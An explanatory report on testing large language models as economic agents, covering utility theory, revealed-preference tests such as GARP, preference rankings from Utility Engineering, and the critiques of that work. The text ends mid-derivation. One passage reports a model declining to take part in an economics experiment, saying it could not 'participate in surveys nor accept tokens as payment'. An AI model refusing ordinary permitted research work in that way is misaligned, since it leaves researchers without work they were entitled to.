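# Large language models as partly rational economic agents: how they respond to incentives and rewards

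## What partial rationality means and how a reward reaches a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a document or conversation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have run economists' experiments on these models, such as splitting a budget between two investments, choosing between a safe payment and a gamble, or dividing a sum with a stranger. Some studies use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, while others examine the models themselves, because developers now build them into agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what might happen to markets if such agents shop, search and bargain for their owners. Anyone who gives an agent a budget has reason to ask whether prices, bonuses and penalties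 will change its choices, and in which direction.

Economics has an exact standard for rationality. A rational agent's choices fit one consistent set of preferences and shift predictably when payoffs change. People fall short of this standard, and a language model could fall short in the same ways or in quite different ones.

### The rational agent

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone who knows the relevant facts, has stable and well-organised preferences, and can calculate which action best satisfies them. The modern version drops most of the psychology and sets conditions on how an agent ranks prospects. A prospect is a list of possible consequences with their probabilities, such as a coin flip between losing €10 and winning €20.

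The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry sets out one such list. Preferences must be complete, so that for any two prospects the agent either ranks one higher or is indifferent between them. They must be transitive: an agent that ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, ranks P at least as high as R. Two more technical conditions rule out consequences that are infinitely better than others, and require that mixing P and Q with the same chance of some third prospect leaves their order alone. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent who meets all of these chooses as if it attached a number, a utility u(x), to every consequence x and then took the prospect with the highest expected utility:

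V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n consequences. The "as if" matters a good deal here. The theorem concerns choices, and the revealed-preference approach that Paul Samuelson founded leaves out whatever reasoning lies behind them. One can therefore ask whether a firm, a pigeon or a computer program meets the conditions without deciding whether it wants anything.

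An incentive is a consequence, stated or actual, that depends on what the agent does. If the utility of one consequence of an action rises by Δ and nothing else changes, the formula implies that the action's expected utility rises by pΔ, where p is the probability of that consequence. The expected utilities of the alternatives stay the same, so a rational agent never becomes less likely to take the action. An agent that was going to take it still does, and one that was not may switch. The condition that nothing else changes is easy to break in practice. In a game, the other players may react to the new payoffs. An unusual payment can also convey information. If a stranger offers a traveller $5,000 to carry a parcel across a border, the traveller has reason to suspect that it contains contraband.

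The other prediction is that the scale of the utilities doesn't affect the ranking of actions. Utility has no natural unit, and multiplying every utility by the same positive number k also multiplies every expected utility by k, which leaves their order unchanged.

People misapply this rule in two ways. The first is to treat dollars as utilities. Somebody with $1,000 in the bank may sensibly prefer a coin flip for $110 to a sure $50, yet prefer a sure $50,000 to a coin flip for $110,000, because the first few thousand dollars help him more than the last few. The second is to forget that the rule covers downsides as well as rewards. If a prize grows tenfold while the work for it stays just as tedious, only some of the utilities have grown, so a rational agent may well work harder. In a remark reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the statistician Leonard Savage took the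 point to an extreme, saying that the theory, taken literally, requires a person who bets on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

### Three weaker standards

Simon thought that such demands made economic man useless as a description of anybody, and he coined the term "bounded rationality" for a replacement suited to agents with limited information and ability to calculate. His best-known simplification reduces payoffs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A man selling his house may settle on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon addressed the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 partly by noting that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Simplifying payoffs can also greatly reduce the calculation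 needed. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, and that searching for clearly winning positions reduced the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

A seller with this kind of bounded rationality is indifferent to money above his threshold. An experimenter who raised the offer from $16,000 to $25,000 would therefore see no effect and might wrongly conclude that price does not matter to the seller.

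Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler used "quasi rational" to describe agents who fail in a different way. Their 1985 article, reprinted as *The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets* (1988), opens with a Shel Silverstein poem in which a boy swaps a dollar bill for two quarters, the quarters for three dimes, the dimes for four nickels and the nickels for five pennies, pleased each time because he has more coins. His preference for more coins is complete and transitive, and he acts on it consistently, so checking his choices against the axioms would not reveal his mistake. His rule gives the right answer when the coins are all of one kind, but errs, always in the same direction, when they differ.

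In *Quasi Rational Economics*, Thaler traced the failures of standard economic models to systematic biases. A quasi-rational agent responds to payoffs in broadly the right direction but makes systematic errors that a fully rational agent would not. A language model could respond with perfect consistency to the wrong feature of a problem.

Errors can also be random. The usual way to describe them is the logit rule, under which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its utility:

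P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and β ≥ 0 is the agent's precision. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, probability concentrates on the best one. If two actions have utilities 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 62% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses this rule to describe models that play economic games.

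The first prediction of the classical theory holds for this kind of agent in a weaker form. At the low precision, raising the better action's utility from 2 to 3 increases its probability from 62% to 73%. The second prediction fails, because multiplying both original utilities by ten, from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, makes the low-precision agent choose the better action 99.3% of the time, the same result as a tenfold increase in precision. Larger stakes therefore make a noisy agent look more rational, which is one reason researchers test the effect of multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a constant. Choices alone also cannot separate the scale of an agent's utilities from its precision, so Abels and colleagues have to fix the scale by assumption before they can estimate anything.

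They caution that using β to describe a model's choices does not imply that the model works out the value of each action correctly and then chooses with some randomness, since faulty reasoning can produce the same pattern. We also can't tell the cause of a disappointing choice from that choice alone. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to the other player's earnings, which would be a preference, or may fail to look beyond the current round, which would be a mistake.

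### Why economists pay their subjects

An experimenter cannot observe people's utilities, which makes it hard to tell whether a choice was a mistake. Experimental economists solved much of this problem for human subjects by paying them according to their choices. Vernon Smith's *Experimental economics* (1976) presents what he called induced value theory and bases the method on the study of "suitably motivated individuals". Let M(a) be the money that a subject earns from action a, and suppose only that the subject prefers more money to less. Then the action that maximises the utility of M(a) also maximises M(a) itself, whatever the shape of the utility function. The experimenter can therefore hand out worthless tokens, promise to redeem them at a known rate, and know what they are worth to each subject.

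Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, insisted that the promise of money for tokens must be real. A subject with no right to the money has no more motive to acquire tokens than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares that carried no claim on the company's earnings or assets.

The full theory rests on five conditions, which *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026) lists. Subjects must always want more of the reward (nonsatiation). The reward must depend on their actions in a way that they understand (saliency), so a fee for turning up does not count. It must be large enough to outweigh boredom, effort and other private concerns (dominance). Subjects should see only their own payoffs, so that envy and generosity do not affect their choices (privacy). Results from the laboratory should also hold outside it (parallelism).

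A language model offered $20 per correct answer has no bank account, buys nothing, and will no longer be a participant in the conversation by the time anyone could pay it. The condition this weakens most is nonsatiation, which requires that a subject always prefer more of the reward to less. Nonsatiation is almost trivially true of people, because money buys whatever they want. Money has no such use for a model, so an experiment can't assume that the model prefers a larger stated sum until someone has shown that it does.

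Saliency partly holds for language models. A prompt can state the payment rule clearly, and a capable model can work out what each action would earn, but usually nobody actually pays. Games played for points come closer to saliency because the points reported to the model depend on its moves.

Dominance is harder to assess than either, because nobody knows whether a model has anything like a dislike of effort that a payment must outweigh. Models do have habits that compete with payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) contrasts choices based on payoffs with patterns that may come from training a model to be helpful and harmless, and no imaginary payment is guaranteed to override those patterns. Some models have refused to take part at all. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues,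 2025), a guide to running such experiments, quotes one that replied that it could not "participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment". Privacy is easy to arrange because the experimenter writes the whole prompt. Parallelism has to be tested empirically, as it does with people.

Wang and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt, which is that models produce answers by sampling from learned probability distributions rather than by making subjective decisions. This seems a less serious problem than the models' lack of any claim to the money, because economists often describe human choice with probability distributions too, and a sampled answer can still depend on payoffs.

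Hypothetical rewards may still work as incentives. Smith allowed that people sometimes attach a "game value" to make-believe profits, which pushes them in the same direction as cash as long as it rises with the profit. He thought experiments that tell subjects to act as if profits were real could be informative, though their results would be more sensitive to the particular experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task. But hypothetical rewards can miss some effects of raising the stakes. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) cites a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people choosing between gambles became more averse to risk when real payoffs were multiplied, but not when hypothetical ones were.

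### Training and sampling

Developers first adjust a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Further training turns it into a chat model that follows instructions and answers questions.

Much of this later training uses rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and developers use its scores to adjust the model's weights. Constitutional AI, another method, favours outputs that fit a set of written principles. Developers can also reward a model directly for meeting a specified goal, such as completing a coding task. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, are typically trained with reinforcement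 learning too.

To generate text, the program gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user can often set. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the token with the highest logit.

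This is the logit choice rule again, with logits in place of utilities and 1/T in place of β. If the tokens "A" and "B" name two options and their logits differ by 1, the option with the higher logit has a probability of 62% at a temperature of 2 and 99.3% at a temperature of 0.2. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that sampling from a language model is mathematically the same as the random-utility model that economists use for human choice, with temperature as the size of the random part.

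The equivalence holds between tokens and their logits, and a logit measures how strongly the model favours a piece of text as the next one. Experiments have to test whether the logit of "A" goes up when option A pays more. Lowering the temperature does not make a model more rational. If the model scores the worse option higher, it picks that option every time at a temperature of zero. The equivalence describes a model's choice best when the model answers with a single token. A model that reasons first samples hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and its final choice depends on that text.

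It is also unclear who the agent is, because a model may answer the same question differently in separate conversations. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) raises the question of which identity or identities a model embodies, and whether this variation is more like one person wavering or many people disagreeing. The axioms constrain one agent's preferences at one time, and people can change their minds without being irrational. Conflicting answers from separate conversations are therefore weaker evidence of incoherence than conflicting answers within one conversation.

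### How a reward arrives

Rewards reach a language model by three routes, and the same word covers all of them in much of the literature.

A stated reward is an offer in the prompt, such as money for each correct answer. The model usually doesn't receive the reward, and the offer can affect the output only as text, by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Researchers have no common practice on whether to state a reward. Of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. Experimental economics ordinarily treats promising a payment and not making it as deception, which the field forbids because it makes later subjects distrustful. This is less of a concern for a model that starts each conversation afresh, although published transcripts could be included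 in the training data of its successors.

A feedback reward is a score or payoff that the experimenter reports after the model has acted. The model then acts again in the same conversation, with the report in its context. This requires several turns and can't be done in a single prompt that contains all the questions. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learned from its scores is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the record and supplies it again.

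A training reward changes the model's weights. The training program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model need not see the score, and the effect persists into every later conversation. Training only selects for outputs that scored well in the past, so a model trained with rewards does not necessarily pursue reward. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an employment contract that cannot cover every contingency: developers can never specify the reward completely, and so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A model could get all its skill from training rewards and still be indifferent to a $20 bonus offered in a prompt. Conversely, training on scored tasks might leave a model responsive to any text that mentions a score.

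### What a response could mean

Suppose that a model solves more problems when the prompt offers $100 for each correct answer. The model may be pursuing payoffs, in the behavioural sense that its output depends on what each action earns. If so, the effect should vary with the amount offered, vanish when the payment no longer depends on the answer, and reverse when correct answers cost money. Replacing dollars with invented tokens of equal stated value should make little difference. Lu and colleagues call this property "incentive sensitivity" and define it as appropriate adaptation to changes in payoffs.

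A reward might also affect a model through imitation of people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) proposes that models, because of how developers train and design them, are implicit computational models of humans. People in the training text try harder for money, so a model that continues such text might write as a person trying harder would. A model that imitates people should reproduce their mistakes as well as their successes, and its behaviour should change with the sort of person the prompt describes. But the training text also contains economics textbooks, as Hadfield and Koh point out. A model that gives the textbook answer to a textbook problem may be imitating an economist, and its choices will look fully rational until the problem differs from those in the textbooks.

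The model may instead be following a cue in the wording. A mention of money could signal that a question is serious and lead to a longer, more careful answer, regardless of the amount or who receives it. Human subjects do something similar when they guess what an experimenter hopes to see. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which adding the sentence "Note that he relies on you" made people more generous. They suspect that heavy training on human approval can similarly lead models to fit their output to what seems to be expected. Offering a payment regardless of the answer is a good test, because it keeps the word "dollars" but removes the incentive.

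Some designs separate the three readings better than others. *Artificial Effort* (2026) crosses an offer of pay for each correct answer with a request to simulate human behaviour, giving four conditions, and adds a neutral prompt that mentions neither. If pay mattered only when the prompt also asked for a simulated human, imitation would be the natural explanation. An effect of pay without that request would be harder to interpret, since a cue could produce it as easily as a concern with payoffs. One model may also fit different readings on different tasks. The distinction matters a great deal when the payoffs or the setting are new, but it may hardly matter to a user when the task and wording are familiar, since all three readings can then predict the same behaviour.

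The experiments therefore have several questions to answer:

- Do a model's choices fit any single set of preferences? For choices under a budget, economists have an exact test, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).
- Do the values that researchers estimate from one task predict what the model chooses in another?
- When an action pays more, or a mistake costs more, do choices move in the right direction, and by roughly the right amount?
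- Does multiplying every payoff by the same number change behaviour that, for a rational agent, it should leave alone?
- Do promised pay and threats improve the work itself, and does a model work harder for outcomes that its own choices rank highly?
- What does a model learn from rewards within a conversation, and what does training on rewards leave behind?
- How much of all this survives new wording, an unfamiliar version of the experiment or a different temperature?

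## Whether a model's choices fit one set of preferences

Researchers can't observe a model's preferences directly, but they can check whether its choices contradict each other. Samuelson's revealed-preference approach infers that a buyer who picks one bundle of goods when another was affordable likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, the buyer must like the first more, because the same money would have bought the second bundle and something extra.

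### Testing choices under a budget

Suppose an agent buys two goods on two occasions. When the prices are 1 and 2, it spends 10 on 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are 2 and 1, it spends 10 on (4, 2). On each occasion the other bundle would have cost only 8, so the agent revealed a strict preference for (2, 4) on the first and for (4, 2) on the second. No utility function can represent both preferences, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

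A contradiction can also run through a chain of purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such cases. It requires that if a chain of choices ranks bundle x at least as high as bundle y, then x was not strictly cheaper than y when the agent bought y. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that an agent whose choices satisfy GARP therefore passes every test of utility maximisation that those data allow. The check requires only the agent's own choices, so it can be run without an external set of correct answers.

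Afriat's proof also shows how to find the utilities. Give each chosen bundle t a utility uₜ and each occasion a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra unit of money at that time. The choices satisfy GARP if some set of these numbers meets the following condition for every pair of occasions s and t:

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t)

In the example, the condition requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

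An agent either passes or fails GARP, and a trivial slip is enough to fail. Economists therefore usually report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat also devised. The index counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 when the agent spent 10, so the CCEI is 0.8. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) interpret such a score to mean that the agent wastes up to 20% of its budget.

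The index can miss a GARP violation when another bundle costs exactly as much as the one chosen. If the agent had bought (4, 3) on the second occasion, that bundle would have cost exactly 10 on the first. The choices would still violate GARP, but even the smallest reduction in e removes the comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random makes such equal costs extremely unlikely.

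### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply this test to a language model, GPT-3.5, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In each of four domains, they asked it 25 times to divide 100 points between two commodities, with random prices each time. In the risk task, the commodities were two assets, only one of which would pay out. In the time task, they were money today and money in a month; in the social task, money for the model and money for a random stranger; and in the food task, meat and tomatoes. They ran each set of 25 decisions 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all, and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample.

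GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP without a single violation in 95 of 100 runs for risk, 89 for time, 81 for social choices and 92 for food. Its average CCEI was higher than people's in every domain. The scores fell sharply when the presentation changed:

| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard version | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
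| GPT-3.5, prices turned round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

A high score means little if the budgets make contradictions unlikely. To check this, Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who picked a random point on every budget line, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. Luck therefore doesn't explain the model's results in the standard version.

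The third row of the table shows the most damaging result, that GPT-3.5 almost stopped responding to prices when they were stated differently. The standard version gave prices as "1 point = X units", and the altered one as "Y points = 1 unit". The same bundles were affordable in both, so a shopper who understood both would buy the same things. Chen and colleagues measured the response to prices with a rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities, which is −1 when the model always buys relatively less of a good as it becomes more expensive. In the standard version, the correlation was between −0.951 and −0.992. In the altered version, it was −0.053 for risk and +0.267 for social choices, where the model tended to buy slightly more of whatever had become more expensive. People also did worse with the unfamiliar formats, but the drop was smaller.

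Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases that are common in text about dividing things, such as "50-50 split" for the reversed prices and "all or nothing" for the list of options. This can be only part of the explanation, because a model that split its points 50-50 in every round would have scored a perfect 1. The low scores must come from rounds in which GPT-3.5 did something else.

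### Newer models, missing payment and larger stakes

In 2025 Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and social tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000. Qwen scored 0.980 for risk and 0.994 for social choices, while Llama scored 0.953 and 0.968. Llama's risk score was lower than that of the human subjects in the 2023 study.

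Listing 21 options no longer lowered the scores of the two large models, but it reduced the small models' scores for risk to 0.902 for Qwen and 0.853 for Llama. The small models scored even lower when all 25 questions came in a single prompt instead of one at a time, with Qwen at 0.739 for risk and Llama at 0.756 for social choices. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with reversed prices, which had affected GPT-3.5 most.

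They also tested whether a promise of payment matters. The standard prompt told the model that one of its 25 decisions, drawn at random, would determine its payoff. Removing this promise lowered GPT-4o's score for risk by 0.004 and had no substantial effect on any model. For risk, the new prompt also replaced an instruction to maximise the payoff with one to choose what the model liked most. Neither change did much, which makes the near-absence of an effect a little more impressive. But a model that already scores 1.000 has no room to improve, so the comparison can't show whether payment would help where choices are poor.

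Qwen's choices became less consistent as the stakes rose. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the dollar return on every point by 10, 100 and 1,000, Qwen's CCEI for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802, and for social choices from 0.994 to 0.991, 0.968 and 0.935. The other three models showed no such decline. A change in Qwen's attitude to risk wouldn't explain this, because all 25 rounds in a run had the same multiplier, and a cautious agent can satisfy GARP as easily as a bold one. One plausible cause is that a model of this size handles large numbers less reliably, though Wang and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

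### Perfect scores from simple rules

A program can score 1 on these tests by following a fixed rule that ignores what the goods are. One such rule is to buy equal amounts of both goods. Of any two bundles chosen this way, the larger has more of both goods and costs more at any prices, so the choices cannot contradict each other. An agent that maximises the smaller of its two quantities would make the same choices. Another rule is to spend half the budget on each good, as an agent would if it maximised the product of the two quantities. With 100 points to divide, the program can follow this second rule by answering "50 and 50" every time, without reading the prices.

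Chen and colleagues knew that a model's choices might simply cluster in one place, so they offered the correlation between prices and quantities as a check. This detects a model that always buys equal amounts of each good, because the ratio of the quantities never changes, but not one that always spends equal sums on each. A fixed sum buys fewer units of a good when its price rises, so a model that spends this way would get a correlation of exactly −1 even though it ignores prices completely.

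GPT-3.5 did not follow that rule in the standard version, because it put more than half its points on the cheaper good. But its choices fit a nearly as simple rule of dividing the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys two units of A or one of B, two thirds of the points go to A. An agent that maximised √x_A + √x_B, where x_A and x_B are the quantities of the two goods, would divide its points this way. In the family of utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted, that agent has equal weights on the two goods and a curvature of 0.5. In all four domains, GPT-3.5's estimated weights lay between 0.501 and 0.512 and its curvature between 0.466 and 0.520. People's curvature ranged from 0.330 to 0.981.

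GPT-3.5's choices imply almost the same taste for spreading money between two assets, between two dates, and between itself and a stranger, and for balancing meat against tomatoes. This would be an odd coincidence if the model really had those tastes. A more natural explanation is that it calculates from the exchange rates and ignores what the goods are. The estimates can't show which explanation is right, because an agent that really had those tastes would make the same choices.

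GARP also allows choices that almost anyone would call mistakes. Suppose two assets are equally likely to pay, and asset A returns $0.20 per point while asset B returns $0.80. Putting all 100 points on A gives an even chance of $20, while putting them on B gives an even chance of $80. A model that always puts all its points on A, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP perfectly. Stricter tests rule this out by requiring the utility function to treat equally likely outcomes alike. Dembo and colleagues applied such tests to 154 people who had chosen among three assets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP perfectly, and none satisfied the conditions for expected utility with equal odds. This is a much harder test than the two-good version in which GPT-4o scored 1.000 for risk. Andrews recommends richer tests for models, which can answer far more questions than a human subject would tolerate.

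Even people who choose consistently in such tasks do not necessarily do so elsewhere. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) invited 1,055 supermarket customers to make 22 investment choices, then scored the consistency of those choices and of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The two scores were uncorrelated. A model's score on a two-asset problem is thus weak evidence about how it would run a shopping account. Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent agent can have terrible objectives.

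### Ranking hundreds of outcomes

The other main method leaves out prices and has models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required the answer A or B. They class the answers as stated preferences, since choosing an outcome does not make it happen.

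The models sometimes answered the same question differently, so Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts its argument into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. If both variances shrink to 0.1, it picks x about 99% of the time.

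Fitting means adjusting all the μs and σs until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios and asked a model about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. Asking about all of them would have been expensive, so they began with a random selection and fitted the μs and σs to the answers. They then chose new pairs whose estimated means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, asked the language model about those, and fitted again. To measure coherence, they checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in pairs they had left out of the fit.

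Accuracy rose steadily with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas coin flips would produce them in a quarter of triples. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, where they could not copy their earlier answers, so their agreement is stronger evidence of a stable ranking than agreement within one conversation would be. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings also stayed much the same across seven languages, altered punctuation, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated computer code.

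The result holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, before testing whether the resulting rankings motivate the models to work. For outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%.

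As in the budget tests, coherent choices do not by themselves show that a model values the outcomes it picks. A model that always picked the outcome with the more cheerful wording would produce no cycles, and a utility model would fit its choices almost perfectly.

### When a model may decline to choose

The best-known finding of *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that forcing the model to choose had created this ranking. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same eleven countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

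Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. Some models always pick A, or always B, when they have no strong preference, and averaging over both orders of the options turns this habit into a 50-50 result. This averaging made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate, which supports their view that the habit expresses indifference. By the same logic, a model that was indifferent between nationalities should have produced ties when forced to choose, but GPT-4o ranked them. It may give neutral answers because it was trained to avoid favouring any nation, and reveal a leaning only when it cannot answer neutrally.

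This defence supports the claim that a lean exists, but not the exchange rate. Equal value on one scale is inconsistent with a strict ranking on the other, though either result alone would be coherent. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so their experiment does not directly test the ten-to-one figure. The problem extends well beyond GPT-4o. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. Forced choices therefore make many models look more decisive than they are.

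### One ranking or several

Other critics accept the use of forced choices but dispute that a model's choices fit a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models choose between every pair of items in four sets of 50. Two sets, on the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, had correct answers. In the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and which person to sacrifice to a runaway car. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels to rule out simple biases.

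They tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually picks i over j and j over k, it should pick i over k at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. All seven models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

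Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random errors can explain such data, but their proof covers only errors that have the same distribution for every item. The Thurstonian model gives each item its own variance. For example, three items could have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. A Thurstonian agent would pick the first over the second almost always, the second over the third 60% of the time, and the first over the third only 69% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the agent has a single ranking. The model can't produce cycles like the one with the athlete, because it always picks the item with the higher mean more than half the time. How often cycles occur therefore matters more than how often the broader violations do.

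As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several rankings and uses one of them for each answer, so its choices can form cycles even though each ranking is consistent. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking with uniform noise, especially for the sacrifices and the half-lives. They did not compare the mixture with a Thurstonian fit, and they acknowledge that correlated errors could look like separate rankings. An extra ranking can also reflect confusion about facts rather than a separate set of values. On the factual questions, DeepSeek-R1-14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

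The number of rankings needed varied widely. DeepSeek-R1-14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 for the sacrifices, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the sacrifices and one for each factual task, but about three for the jokes. All seven models are small by 2026 standards, and Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence improves with size, so the largest current models may be closer to Gemma 4 than to DeepSeek-R1-14B. More reasoning also seems to help. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models often violated the axioms of expected utility, but did so much less when they used more tokens for reasoning.

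A capable model's answers will usually fit one utility function if the question format stays fixed, but a change of format can require a different function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses flights, apartments and hotel rooms to test whether one dollar value per item can account for a model's average answers to several types of query about the same traveller or tenant. The answers failed this test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds that models are coherent about the economic content of a choice but sensitive to features that should be irrelevant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of revealed-preference tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

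## Estimating what models value and predicting their other choices

If a model passes a consistency test, its choices fit some utility function, but the test doesn't identify which one. To estimate it, economists write down a function with a few unknown weights, such as the weight on another person's income, and look for the values that best explain the observed choices. If the weights describe something lasting about the model, they should also predict its choices in tasks not used in the estimate, which is a harder test.

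### From choices to weights

We can infer how a doctor weighs a missed illness against a false alarm from the probability at which she starts diagnosing the illness. Suppose she diagnoses it whenever its probability is above 20%, and otherwise sends the patient home. At exactly 20%, she must consider the two decisions equally bad. Diagnosing the illness would be wrong 80% of the time and sending the patient home would be wrong 20% of the time, so she must consider a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm.

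Real choices rarely switch at one sharp point, so economists add the logit rule, under which an agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option. Any candidate set of weights then implies a probability for each choice the agent made, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three choices, the likelihood is 0.162. A computer searches for the weights with the highest likelihood. This recovers only relative weights, because scaling up all the utilities has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the agent's precision, meaning how consistently it chooses the better option.

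For choices that affect someone else's income, a common starting point is the function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For two people it is

U = x − a·max(x − y, 0) − b·max(y − x, 0)

where x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other person's. The weight a measures how much the agent dislikes being ahead, and b how much it dislikes being behind. (Economists usually write these weights as β and α.)

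Suppose the agent divides 10 units and keeps x of them, where x is at least 5. The other person gets 10 − x, so the agent is ahead by 2x − 10, and

U = x − a(2x − 10) = (1 − 2a)x + 10a

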